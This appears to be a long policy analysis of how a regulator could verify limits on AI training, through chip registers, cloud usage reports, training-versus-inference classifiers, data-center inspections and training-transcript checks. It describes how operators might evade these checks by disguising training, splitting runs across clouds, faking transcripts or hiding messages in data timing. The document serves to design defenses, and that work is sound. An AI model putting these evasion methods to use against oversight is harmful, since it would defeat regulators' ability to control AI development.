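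ATF rarely comes close to inspecting dealers as often as the law allows. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the agency made 4,581 compliance inspections in fiscal year 2002, when there were about 104,000 licensees. At that rate, visiting them all would have taken more than 22 years, while ATF's goal was to visit each one every three years. *Only 42 percent of dealers are inspected*, by the gun control group Everytown, cites a later inspector general review which found that most dealers still went more than five years without a visit. ATF's figures for fiscal year 2024 show about 9,700 inspections for some 130,000 licensees, a somewhat better average of one visit every 13 years.

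Limiting routine inspections to one a year would do more harm in a chip law than in a firearms law. An owner who had just been inspected would know that the next routine inspection was at least 12 months away, which is long enough for several prohibited training runs. Inspectors therefore need to be able to return the following week, even if they seldom do.

Another rider bars ATF from requiring dealers to count their own stock, so a shop may not notice a missing gun until an inspector compares the shelves with the sales book. Nuclear plants must check their own stock against their records at least once a year. A chip law without this requirement would lose most of the benefit of serial numbers.

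### The register of machine guns and silencers

The United States does register some guns under the National Firearms Act of 1934, which covers machine guns, silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and destructive devices such as grenades. ATF records the serial number and owner of each one. An owner must get ATF's approval before selling a registered weapon, and a private buyer must submit fingerprints and a photograph. Congress rewrote parts of the Act in 1968, after the Supreme Court's self-incrimination ruling in *Haynes v. United States*. Section 926(a)'s ban on new registration rules does not affect this register, because Congress created it by statute.

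The National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record is the closest American model for a chip register, because it has an entry for every item and every transfer needs approval first. It covers far fewer items than a general gun registry would, but still has many mistakes. In a 2007 review by the Justice Department's inspector general, nearly half of the ATF investigators surveyed said the register disagreed with a dealer's actual stock always or most of the time. Registering chips at the factory and updating entries electronically should prevent some of these errors, but owners would still need a quick way to correct a wrong entry before an inspector treated it as evidence of smuggling.

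The Act imposed a $200 tax, more than $4,000 in today's money, on making or transferring a weapon. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1937 as a use of Congress's power to tax. In July 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero for everything except machine guns and destructive devices, starting on January 1, 2026. The House had also voted to take silencers off the register, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that a budget bill could not do that. Buyers of silencers therefore no longer pay the tax but still have to register them.

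Gun groups sued in cases including *Brown v. ATF* and *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*. They argue that a register tied to a $0 tax no longer raises revenue, so the power to tax cannot justify it. The government has defended the register partly under Congress's power over interstate commerce. A chip law should rely on the commerce power from the start. That power is much easier to apply to chips than to a silencer made at home, because chips cost about $30,000 each and cross several borders before they reach a data center.

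### Canada's long-gun registry

Canada tried to register every rifle and shotgun. When Parliament debated the law in 1995, the Department of Justice said the whole firearms program would cost taxpayers a net C$2 million, because fees would pay for nearly all of it. By March 2005 the net cost had reached C$946 million, according to the auditor general. That figure includes licensing owners and registering handguns, so registering rifles and shotguns accounted for only part of it. Several provinces refused to run the program, applicants made many mistakes on the forms, and the government kept changing the computer system.

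Most of the money went on setting up the program. In 2010 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which ran the registry by then, estimated that long-gun registration cost only C$1.1 million to C$3.6 million a year. Parliament therefore abolished it after paying for the setup, when keeping it would have cost little. A chip register would have far fewer filers, most of whom already keep electronic inventories, so Canada's total is a poor guide to what it would cost. The overrun is more useful as a warning about building the software while the rules are still changing.

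Canada's long-gun registry held about 7.1 million rifles and shotguns by 2012. Nobody knows what share of the country's guns that was, because estimates of the total ranged from under 8 million to well over 10 million. A chip regulator could check its register more easily, by comparing it with production at a handful of factories. In 2006, the Canadian government began an amnesty for owners who had not registered their long guns and kept extending it, so these owners had little reason to register late.

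Evidence on whether the Canadian registry helped is mixed. Police checked it more than 17,000 times a day, a figure supporters often quoted, but many of these checks ran automatically when officers looked up a name or address for some other reason. A 2012 study by the physician Caillin Langmann found no clear effect of the country's gun laws on homicide, but a 2011 study by the criminologist Étienne Blais and colleagues linked the 1995 law to fewer homicides. That law introduced licensing and registration within a few years of each other, so it is hard to attribute any effect to either one. A chip register would be even harder to evaluate, because if no prohibited training came to light, officials could not easily tell whether the register had deterred it or failed to detect it.

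Canada's Parliament repealed the long-gun registry in April 2012 and ordered the records destroyed. Officials had erased them for every province except Quebec by the end of October. Quebec sued to keep its records and lost in the Supreme Court in 2015, by five votes to four. The province then built its own registry, but by the January 2019 deadline owners had registered only about a fifth of its estimated 1.6 million long guns.

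Since 2020 the federal government has banned more than 2,000 models of what it calls assault-style firearms, including many that owners had once listed in the long-gun registry. Because the registry data had been deleted, the government has had to rely heavily on owners to come forward. Supporters of registration can fairly say that the deletion made a lawful policy harder to carry out, and opponents that the government eventually banned guns it had once asked people to register.

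### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to limit the regulation of computers before a register exists. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first general law of this kind. It covers state restrictions on the lawful private ownership or use of computing resources, including hardware, that infringe rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." The act counts permits and administrative practices as government actions.

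A Montana chip register might survive this test. A court could decide that registration restricts nothing, because owners who file a form remain free to use their chips. A rule that forbade running unregistered chips, or made owners wait for permission to move chips, would more clearly be a restriction. The act's list of compelling interests is open-ended, so the state could argue that preventing a catastrophe is one, but it would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. The act also protects only lawful purposes, so it would not protect a training run that another law prohibited.

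Montana's legislature could also pass a chip law that overrides the act, because an ordinary statute cannot bind a later legislature. That would be harder if judges accepted the act's finding that Montana's constitution already contains the right to compute.

Arizona passed a narrower law in 2025. It stops cities and counties from restricting lawful computing in a residence, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2342*. It would not affect a register run by the state, or one that covered only data centers. In 2026 the legislature passed a broader bill, but the governor vetoed it. That bill would have limited state agencies' power to make rules about AI or computing resources, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2592*.

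The Ohio General Assembly's pending *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would be a more direct obstacle. It would make agencies and local governments meet a similar test for any rule or permit requirement that restricts lawful possession of a computing resource. But the legislature could still create a register itself, because the bill doesn't count it as a state agency. The bill left committee in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), and will lapse at the end of the year unless both chambers pass it.

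Similar proposals have stalled elsewhere. New Hampshire's House killed a constitutional amendment in January 2026, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) reports that an ordinary bill there went to further study. South Carolina's bill went to a House committee in January, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists Virginia's as dead. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) says most of these bills draw on a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative policy group, and criticizes them for weakening local government.

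None of these laws would block a federal register, because valid federal law overrides state law, and Montana's act disclaims any effect on federal law. Congress would still need its own inspectors, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers. A state that disliked a chip register could therefore refuse to help with it, much as several Canadian provinces did with the gun registry.

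The federal government might also allow state registers. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws listed rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure" among those the federal government should not override, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). That phrase probably refers more to matters like land and electricity than to lists of chips. Even if states could create registers, a company could easily avoid one by building its next data center in another state, such as Montana.

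### Gun owners and chip owners

About a third of American adults own a gun, and the Second Amendment protects their right to do so. Far fewer people or companies own large numbers of AI chips, and the Constitution does not specifically protect owning computers. Most owners of large numbers of chips are probably companies, which already report to tax and securities regulators. A registry limited to large clusters should therefore provoke much less public anger than a gun registry.

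Even with few opponents, a register could still be weakened, because the largest companies it would cover can afford a great deal of lobbying. They could copy the gun riders, which are an easy way to limit a register without attracting much attention. A sentence in a spending bill can forbid a regulator to make its database searchable without changing the law that created it.

The comparison with guns also gets closer as the registration threshold falls. Better algorithms could bring even a 16-chip threshold down to the level of ordinary gaming computers within a few years. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault imagine a family who learn that their home server is too powerful to run without special approval. They warn that a limit aimed at the largest developers makes lower limits easier to pass later. Supporters of a chip register can't dismiss this warning as a slippery-slope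 argument, because their own plans require the threshold to keep falling.

Chip owners would also have some reason to fear confiscation, because Scher and colleagues' draft agreement could force small owners to move their chips into monitored buildings. A legislature that adopted such a plan could not honestly tell owners that the register was only a list. It could offer them a fair price for their chips, and it could require a new vote before the register covered any computer in a private home. That requirement would reassure many people, but once a few gaming computers were enough for prohibited training, the register would not include them until the legislature acted.

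## Usage reports from cloud operators

A chip register does not record rentals, so if a developer rents 2,000 H100s for three weeks to train a model, the regulator has to ask the cloud operator who used them.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving cloud operators a role like that of banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and ask about suspicious transactions. Operators would record how much computing their largest customers used, check what those customers said about their work, and cut off any who broke the rules. The proposal covers only customers who rent enough chips to train the most powerful models, so it would not affect most of a cloud company's customers.

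### What an operator can see

Heim and colleagues studied operators' privacy policies and interviewed six cloud companies to learn what they already record.

| Information | Do operators collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips rented, and for how long | Yes | Hardly at all |
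| Power use, and network traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by changing how the job runs |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, by changing how the job runs |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the most useful. The operator wants to bill for more chip-hours and the customer wants to pay for fewer, so an error in either direction should bring a complaint. Records of the customer's identity are less reliable, because a shell company can have a real address and a working bank account. For large customers, Heim and colleagues suggest the more thorough checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning a report on the company's ultimate owners.

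Operators normally can't see which model a customer is training, what data it uses or what the model can do, so their reports are little help in enforcing a limit on capability. Heim and colleagues reject letting operators read customers' code and data, which would also raise questions about privacy rights. They put more hope in confidential computing, a feature of the H100 and some other chips. It could let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as which data it used, while keeping the rest secret, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested it for this purpose.

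### American rules on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. Each company would need a written identification program suited to its risks. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* notes that American resellers would need one too. Under the proposal, Commerce could also restrict customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

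The proposal would also have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to report "known instances" of foreign persons training large models that could help with cyberattacks, according to the National Law Review. That wording is weak because an operator that never examines its customers' work will know of very few instances. The requirement also didn't cover American customers, who had to report their own training runs under Executive Order 14110.

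Commerce has not finished the rule. The public comment period closed in April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still lists it as not enacted. The proposal rested on two executive orders, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. Trump revoked Order 14110, which called for the duty to report AI training. Order 13984 of January 2021 appears without any mention of revocation in a March 2026 Federal Register notice, so Commerce could probably still finish the part of the rule that requires identity checks.

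A different American rule on rented chips took effect on November 19, 2026. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that from 2009 until the rule took effect, the Commerce Department's export control office (BIS) did not count renting computing power to a foreign company as an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that nobody could ship to it without a license. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to close that route.

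Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know the center will provide "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days.

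Two features of the export rule would suit a training ban. It adds up the computing power of data centers that work together, and it applies based on where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. But it does not distinguish training from inference, and it again excludes American customers.

### Telling training from inference

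An operator can first check the size of the rental. Thousands of chips on one very fast network suggest training, while a rental too small for a prohibited run needs no further attention. To check the remaining customers, Heim and colleagues propose that the operator run known examples of training and inference on each type of cluster it offers and record how the chips behave. It would use the recordings to build a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs into categories. Customers would declare their work, and staff would investigate when the classifier's result did not match the declaration or its result was uncertain.

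Training and inference behave differently because training has extra steps. Inference consists only of a forward pass, in which data goes through the model and produces an output. Training also has a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then an optimizer update, which changes the weights. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this update makes training especially easy to recognize. The chip's power use briefly drops during the update, probably because the chip spends most of that time moving numbers to and from memory.

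In a large training cluster, the chips also stop calculating at each step to exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because the mix of users' requests keeps changing. Network traffic differs too, since a training cluster sends huge amounts of data between its own servers and little to the internet, whereas a chatbot constantly receives questions and sends answers.

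*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier on readings that an operator can collect without slowing the customer's work. The researchers recorded nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine models of Nvidia chip ranging from a laptop card to the B200. Over 1,404 runs, the classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It did worse when the researchers disguised the training. A classifier built on readings from one data center chip was more than 90% accurate on another, but one built on readings from consumer cards often fell below 50% on data center chips.

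Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that were not training. Suppose 500 customers rent enough chips for a prohibited run, and 490 of them only run finished models. At that rate, the operator would flag 15 innocent customers along with the 10 that were training. The operator could manage phoning those 15 customers, but reporting them automatically to a regulator would be unfair, so a person should look at each case first.

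Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method well suited to checking customer declarations. Kimpson recorded the current that an H200 drew while idle and during inference, then flagged anything that did not match. The method caught at least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training without using any examples of training. But it depends on a good reference recording. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle. When the recording included hidden training, the monitor could miss later training with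 no sign of a problem.

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is a low rate for one chip. At that rate, 2,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 230 false alarms an hour, so an operator would have to combine the readings before acting on them.

None of these three experiments used more than eight chips at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter on the supply to a whole data center. With two readings a second, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the data came from a mathematical model, and any other work whose power use had a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Cloud companies could improve on this evidence fairly easily, since they have power records from real clusters and often know what those clusters were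 doing.

An operator can also make training impractical for customers who say they only need inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links can carry text answers but not the much larger results that chips exchange during training.

### A report on one customer

Suppose a company rents 2,000 H100s for 20 days. The operator's report might look like this:

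| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Customer | Legal name, ultimate owners, method of payment |
| Chips | 2,000 H100s in one building, on one fast network |
| Time | 20 days, or 960,000 chip-hours |
| Average utilization | 40% |
| Power | Up to 2.55 megawatts for the servers |
| Network traffic | Heavy between servers, light to the internet |
| Type of work | Training, according to both customer and classifier |

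The total is:

2,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 1,728,000 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the law forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator can be sure that no such run took place entirely within this rental. Even at peak 8-bit speed for all 20 days, the chips could have performed only 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. But the customer might have used the rental to continue training a model that had already taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP elsewhere, which could have pushed the total over the limit.

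If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the report justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The customer may have legally trained five separate models, each with about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Heim and colleagues would let customers show this with their own records, which the operator would check against its measurements.

The utilization figure is also open to dispute. Ordinary monitoring software shows how much of the time a chip was busy, not how many operations it performed. If the true figure was 25%, the total falls to 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, below the limit. A law could avoid that argument by assuming a fixed utilization unless the customer proves a lower one.

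A customer could finish training a model and leave before the operator files a quarterly report, so operators should report large rentals before they begin. Heim and colleagues go further and suggest that an operator could refuse access until the customer proves it has notified the government of its training run.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, some chips may produce the model's attempts at tasks while others update its weights. Suppose the customer in the example used 1,600 chips to produce attempts and 400 to update weights. A classifier that examined each chip separately would probably label the 1,600 as inference. If the regulator then counted only the other 400 chips, at the same utilization, the total would fall from 1.4 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP and the run would look legal.

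*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. The 2026 experiments don't show how serious this problem is, because none of them lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs.

Network traffic may help distinguish the 1,600 chips from a chatbot service. The chips need frequent copies of the updated weights and send their output mainly to other chips, while a chatbot service can use the same weights for weeks and sends its output to the public. An operator could treat all the chips that exchange weights and attempts as one job and report their combined total. The law would have to state that producing attempts for training counts as training.

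That definition still leaves a gap, because a company with a popular chatbot can save the chatbot's answers and users' reactions, then train on them months later. The operator's measurements would not distinguish those answers from any others, since only the company's later use of them differs. Counting all of a chatbot's computation as training would make most large AI services illegal under a low limit, so legislators would probably have to accept the gap.

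### Several clouds, resellers and in-house operators

A customer could rent 300 H100s for 20 days from each of seven operators, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each operator would report about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but the whole training run would have used 1.4 × 10²⁴. Criminals similarly split large bank deposits into small ones, which is called structuring. The regulator has to add up the reports by ultimate owner, as with purchases from several sellers, and the reports must cover rentals far below the training limit.

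Heim and colleagues also propose that operators estimate the computing speed available to each customer, since a customer who rents enough for a prohibited run and leaves partway through may be finishing it elsewhere. The data entering and leaving clusters, which operators already meter, can provide another clue. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so a file of that size leaving one cloud just before a similar one arrives at another would be worth asking about.

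Resellers rent chips in bulk from cloud operators and rent them out in smaller amounts. The operator has the power and network readings but may know only the reseller's name, while the reseller knows the customer but may have none of the readings. Both should report, using a shared number for each rental so that the regulator can match their reports. The operator should also have to shut off any large block of chips for which the reseller won't name a user.

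Companies such as Google and Meta train models on their own chips, so no outside customer receives a bill that it could dispute. Heim and colleagues would not let a company escape the rules by calling its training internal use. They would also give more scrutiny to close partnerships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, where they see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting." Their suggestions include protection for whistleblowers and operating licenses that a company could lose.

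The readings are also less reliable when a company runs its own data center. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a cloud customer controls only its own programs, whereas an owner controls all the software and could send the regulator false readings unless the chips were protected against tampering. Some of the companies most capable of a prohibited training run own their data centers, so their usage reports would be among the least trustworthy. Sensors like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used don't depend on the owner's software, but the regulator would need access to the building to install them and make sure nobody interfered with them.

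## What inspectors check inside a data center

Inspectors compare what an operator has declared with what is in the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" because it needs trained people more than new technology. The paper adds that inspection takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Suppose an operator has declared one building with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, and says they only run finished models for customers. A visit could go like this:

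| Step | What inspectors compare | False declaration it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before the visit | Floor plan, chip list, network diagram and job logs with the register | Records that contradict each other |
| Arrival | Identity papers with names the operator sent in advance | A staged visit |
| Walk through the building | Rooms with the floor plan | An undeclared hall |
| Power supply | Metered electricity with the needs of the declared chips | Extra chips, or "idle" chips that are running |
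| Chip count | Chips in the racks with the register | Missing or extra chips |
| Serial numbers | A random sample with the register | Borrowed or dead chips that stand in for missing ones |
| Network | Cables and switches with the diagram | A training cluster declared as separate inference groups |
| Logs | Job records with power readings and bills | A job left out or described falsely |
| Interviews | Staff accounts with each other and with the records | Any of these, if the staff know of it |
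| Seals and cameras | The site now with the site at the last visit | Changes between visits |

Advance notice of an inspection gives an operator time to collect documents, which may take days, but also time to hide violations. The operator can stop a prohibited job in minutes and could bring in borrowed servers overnight. A regulator should therefore collect the documents as routine filings and announce only the visit itself, perhaps a day ahead.

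*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains why inspectors should check whom they are talking to. In 2026, prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. During an inspection, one of them posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

Inspectors can check the floor plan most easily before the building is finished. The IAEA visits nuclear plants during construction to make sure nobody builds in hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centers. In a finished building, the electricity meter is a useful second check. The 1,250 servers draw up to 12.75 megawatts, and a hidden hall with another 1,000 H100s could increase the power draw by a tenth. A hundred hidden chips would add only 1%, which an ordinary change in customer demand could easily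 hide.

Inspectors check the network by tracing its cables. If the operator has declared groups of 128 chips with only slow links between them, inspectors look for fast cables between the groups, which would turn them back into a training cluster. They should also trace every line that leaves the building, since it could connect the chips to others elsewhere.

Interviews work because large projects involve many people, who would all have to tell the same lie. Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly credited contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A secret run could use a much smaller, carefully chosen team, and AI may take over some of the engineering. Inspectors should therefore also interview the technicians who replace chips and cables, because they know which halls are busy.

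Seals are harder to use on working servers than on stored nuclear material. If about 5% of chips fail each year, as CNAS estimated for the A100, technicians at a site with 10,000 chips would have to replace 500 a year and break a seal more than once a day. Sealing makes more sense for idle servers and network cabinets. For working servers, cameras could show who opened a server and what they took out.

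### How many chips to check

Inspectors rarely have time to examine every chip. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with containers of material, and calculate the size of their sample with this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of declared chips, D is the number of false ones, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. If inspectors check n chips, the chance of missing any one false chip is about 1 − n/N, so the chance of missing all D is about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D)). CNAS's formula for checking a national register gives similar numbers, but assumes inspectors can draw the same chip twice.

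If a data center has 10,000 chips and inspectors accept a 5% chance (β) of missing every false one, they need to check about 30 chips when 1,000 are false, but about 1,700 when only 16 are. Those 1,700 would be spread over about 970 of the 1,250 servers, so inspectors might as well read every serial number.

The number of missing chips that inspectors aim to detect, D, should depend on the training limit. If the law set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors might set D at 100, because 100 chips could finish a run of that size in ten months. Detecting a loss of 100 chips would take 295 checks.

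The formula holds only if inspectors recognize every false chip they check. If they would spot only half of them by glancing at the label, they need twice as many checks. Shavit describes a more thorough check, in which the inspector confirms the serial number, reads the chip's activity records and looks for physical tampering. Shavit assumes that each inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, and at that rate a team of ten could finish 295 checks in about 11 days. The inspectors should draw the sample only after they arrive, so that the operator can't prepare those chips.

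An operator that doesn't want inspectors in its data center could send the chosen servers to a neutral site, which Shavit thinks security-conscious companies might prefer. Inspectors could check serial numbers there, but not the data center's floor plan, power supply or network.

### Reconstructing a past training run

All 10,000 chips could pass these checks even if they had carried out a prohibited training run the month before. Shavit's proposal is meant to reveal such a run afterwards. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip would pause the chip's work and copy the model weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It would also compute a hash of the weights, a short code that would no longer match if the copy were changed. The chip would store the hash where the operator could not alter it, or send it to the regulator. An inspector could later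 demand the copy and check it against the hash. The timing has to be random because an operator who could predict it could load harmless weights just beforehand.

A large model is spread over many chips, so the copy from each chip contains only a fragment of the weights, and an inspector can learn little from it alone. The developer would therefore also have to keep a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). To test a transcript, an inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training steps between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The hardware introduces small random differences, so the inspector accepts a close match.

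A genuine transcript shows how much computation the training run took and which data it used. It also includes the finished model, which the regulator can test, so transcripts would help enforce limits on capability as well as computation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could also review the code for forbidden training methods. This could catch a company that developed such a method on a secret cluster and then used it for a large run on its declared chips.

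Inspectors need to check few chips if the training run is large. Shavit calculates that they would need about 770 chip checks a year at an operator with 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the number rises to 24,300. A snapshot proves a violation only if the chip saved it after the model had passed the legal limit, so these figures apply to runs that continue to twice the limit. A regulator could compensate by using half the legal limit as the threshold when planning inspections.

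Faking a transcript may be easier than hiding the chips. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments between checkpoints and 100 are false. Repeating 30 segments chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one and takes 3% of the original computation. But a developer could cut a long stretch of forbidden training out of the transcript and present the weights from before and after it as consecutive checkpoints. Only one segment would then be false, and inspectors would have to repeat 950 at random for the same chance of finding it. That segment would probably show an unusually large change in the weights, so inspectors should start with the largest changes. A careful cheat would try to smooth out the jump, and researchers have already found ways to fool an early version of this method.

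Shavit suggests several defenses. Regulators could require developers to start every run from random weights generated by a known program, so that they couldn't pass off one long run as several short ones. Developers could also be required to file a hash of the settings and data before training starts, when they can't yet know what weights will result. Filing a hash of the data in advance doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during the run. Regulators could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Shavit still leaves the design of a secure and efficient test as an open problem.

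### What works on chips already installed

Scher and Thiergart rated many of these methods in late 2024. The table shows their feasibility ratings, their estimates of the preparation needed, and whether each method works on chips already in use.

| Method | Installed chips? | Rating or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Register of owners and locations | Yes | High, under a year |
| Inspectors identify and count chips | Yes | High, under a year |
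| Joint monitoring of doors and perimeter | Yes | High, under two years |
| Tamper-evident seals or packaging | Some kinds | High, one to five years |
| Location checks by reply time | Only if their private keys are secure | High, two to four years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Yes | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processor in a tamper-proof box around the chip | Yes | Under two years to design and test |
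| The same security built into the chip | No | Perhaps three to five years |
| Repeating parts of declared jobs | Yes | Needs a data center that both sides trust |

The methods that could start within a year establish where chips are. Most methods for establishing what the chips did need development first, and the estimates assume that this development is funded. Shavit's snapshots also need security features that many older chips lack, although inspectors can still repeat parts of a declared job without those features.

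Baker and colleagues add a way to combine the methods. They describe six "layers," each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- security features inside the AI chip
- network taps, which copy a sample of the data that chips exchange
- external sensors, such as power meters, together with repeated calculations
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

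Combining checks is useful in the third layer. Inspectors can repeat part of a declared job to confirm that it was real, but this doesn't rule out other jobs. A power meter can measure how hard the chips worked in total, without identifying what they were doing. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the measured work, little of that work could have been a secret run.

Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, but a precise system might need one device per chip, or millions in total. The most thorough taps would also require changes to the network hardware next to the chip. Security features inside the chip would give the clearest view, but Baker and colleagues expect current features to have flaws that manufacturers can't fix after production. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

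The six layers are not fully independent. A company that limits a secret training run to a few loyal employees weakens whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence sources together. But anyone who tampers with a chip or a sensor needs helpers, any of whom might talk.

These studies mostly assume that a powerful state is cheating, possibly with its chipmakers' help. A national regulator usually faces a single company and can get technical help from the chip's manufacturer, so some methods that are too weak for a treaty between the United States and China could be good enough for domestic law. This is less true of companies that design their own chips, such as Google.

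Kimpson's current monitor depends on a reference recording that an operator could corrupt. Inspectors can also prevent this by watching the operator make the recording and reviewing the code. With an uncorrupted recording, the monitor detected training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

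### Keeping weights and customer data secret

A training transcript contains almost everything a developer wants to protect, including the weights, the data and the methods. Showing it to inspectors would create a serious risk of theft, and showing them a cloud operator's records would also expose its customers. Lawfare points out that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it reveals only the agreed result.

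Shavit's solution is a trusted cluster, a small group of chips with no outside connection. The developer first gives the regulator only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the real files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, repeats the chosen segments and reports whether the transcript passed. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, the regulator would supply and run the machines, so that the developer could not fake the result. The developer would control the room and search people leaving it, so that nobody could take the files out. Nobody has yet shown that such a cluster could withstand a determined attack from either side.

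Confidential computing could make a separate cluster unnecessary. The chip runs an agreed program in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, and can prove which code is running in the enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that repeats selected blocks of training inside an enclave, then compares the hashes and numerical results. Several enclaves can check different blocks at the same time. The weak point is the hardware. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024 alone.

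A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing anything about the inputs, so inspectors don't need to trust the hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the computation needed to produce these proofs as the main problem. Recomputing a few checkpoints takes much less, but gives only statistical assurance. In 2023, Shavit ruled out cryptographic proofs as too inefficient for the largest training runs.

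Inspectors could also record the data entering and leaving the building without reading it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every data cable to the outside that store only hashes. An auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash, and a protected facility would check it. This is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of an undeclared job. The design also includes a gateway that removes messages hidden in the timing of the data, which hashes would miss. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

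*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Its system could in principle use off-the-shelf parts and work with existing chips. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure the devices were installed and wired correctly.

### Pilots in 2025 and 2026

The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AISI and Anthropic have demonstrated that an outside body can run a confidential safety test on an AI model without taking its weights away. However, testing a finished model is much easier than proving how a company trained it.

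Two companies are now working on the harder problem. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that repeats declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200s fitted with network taps. It also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

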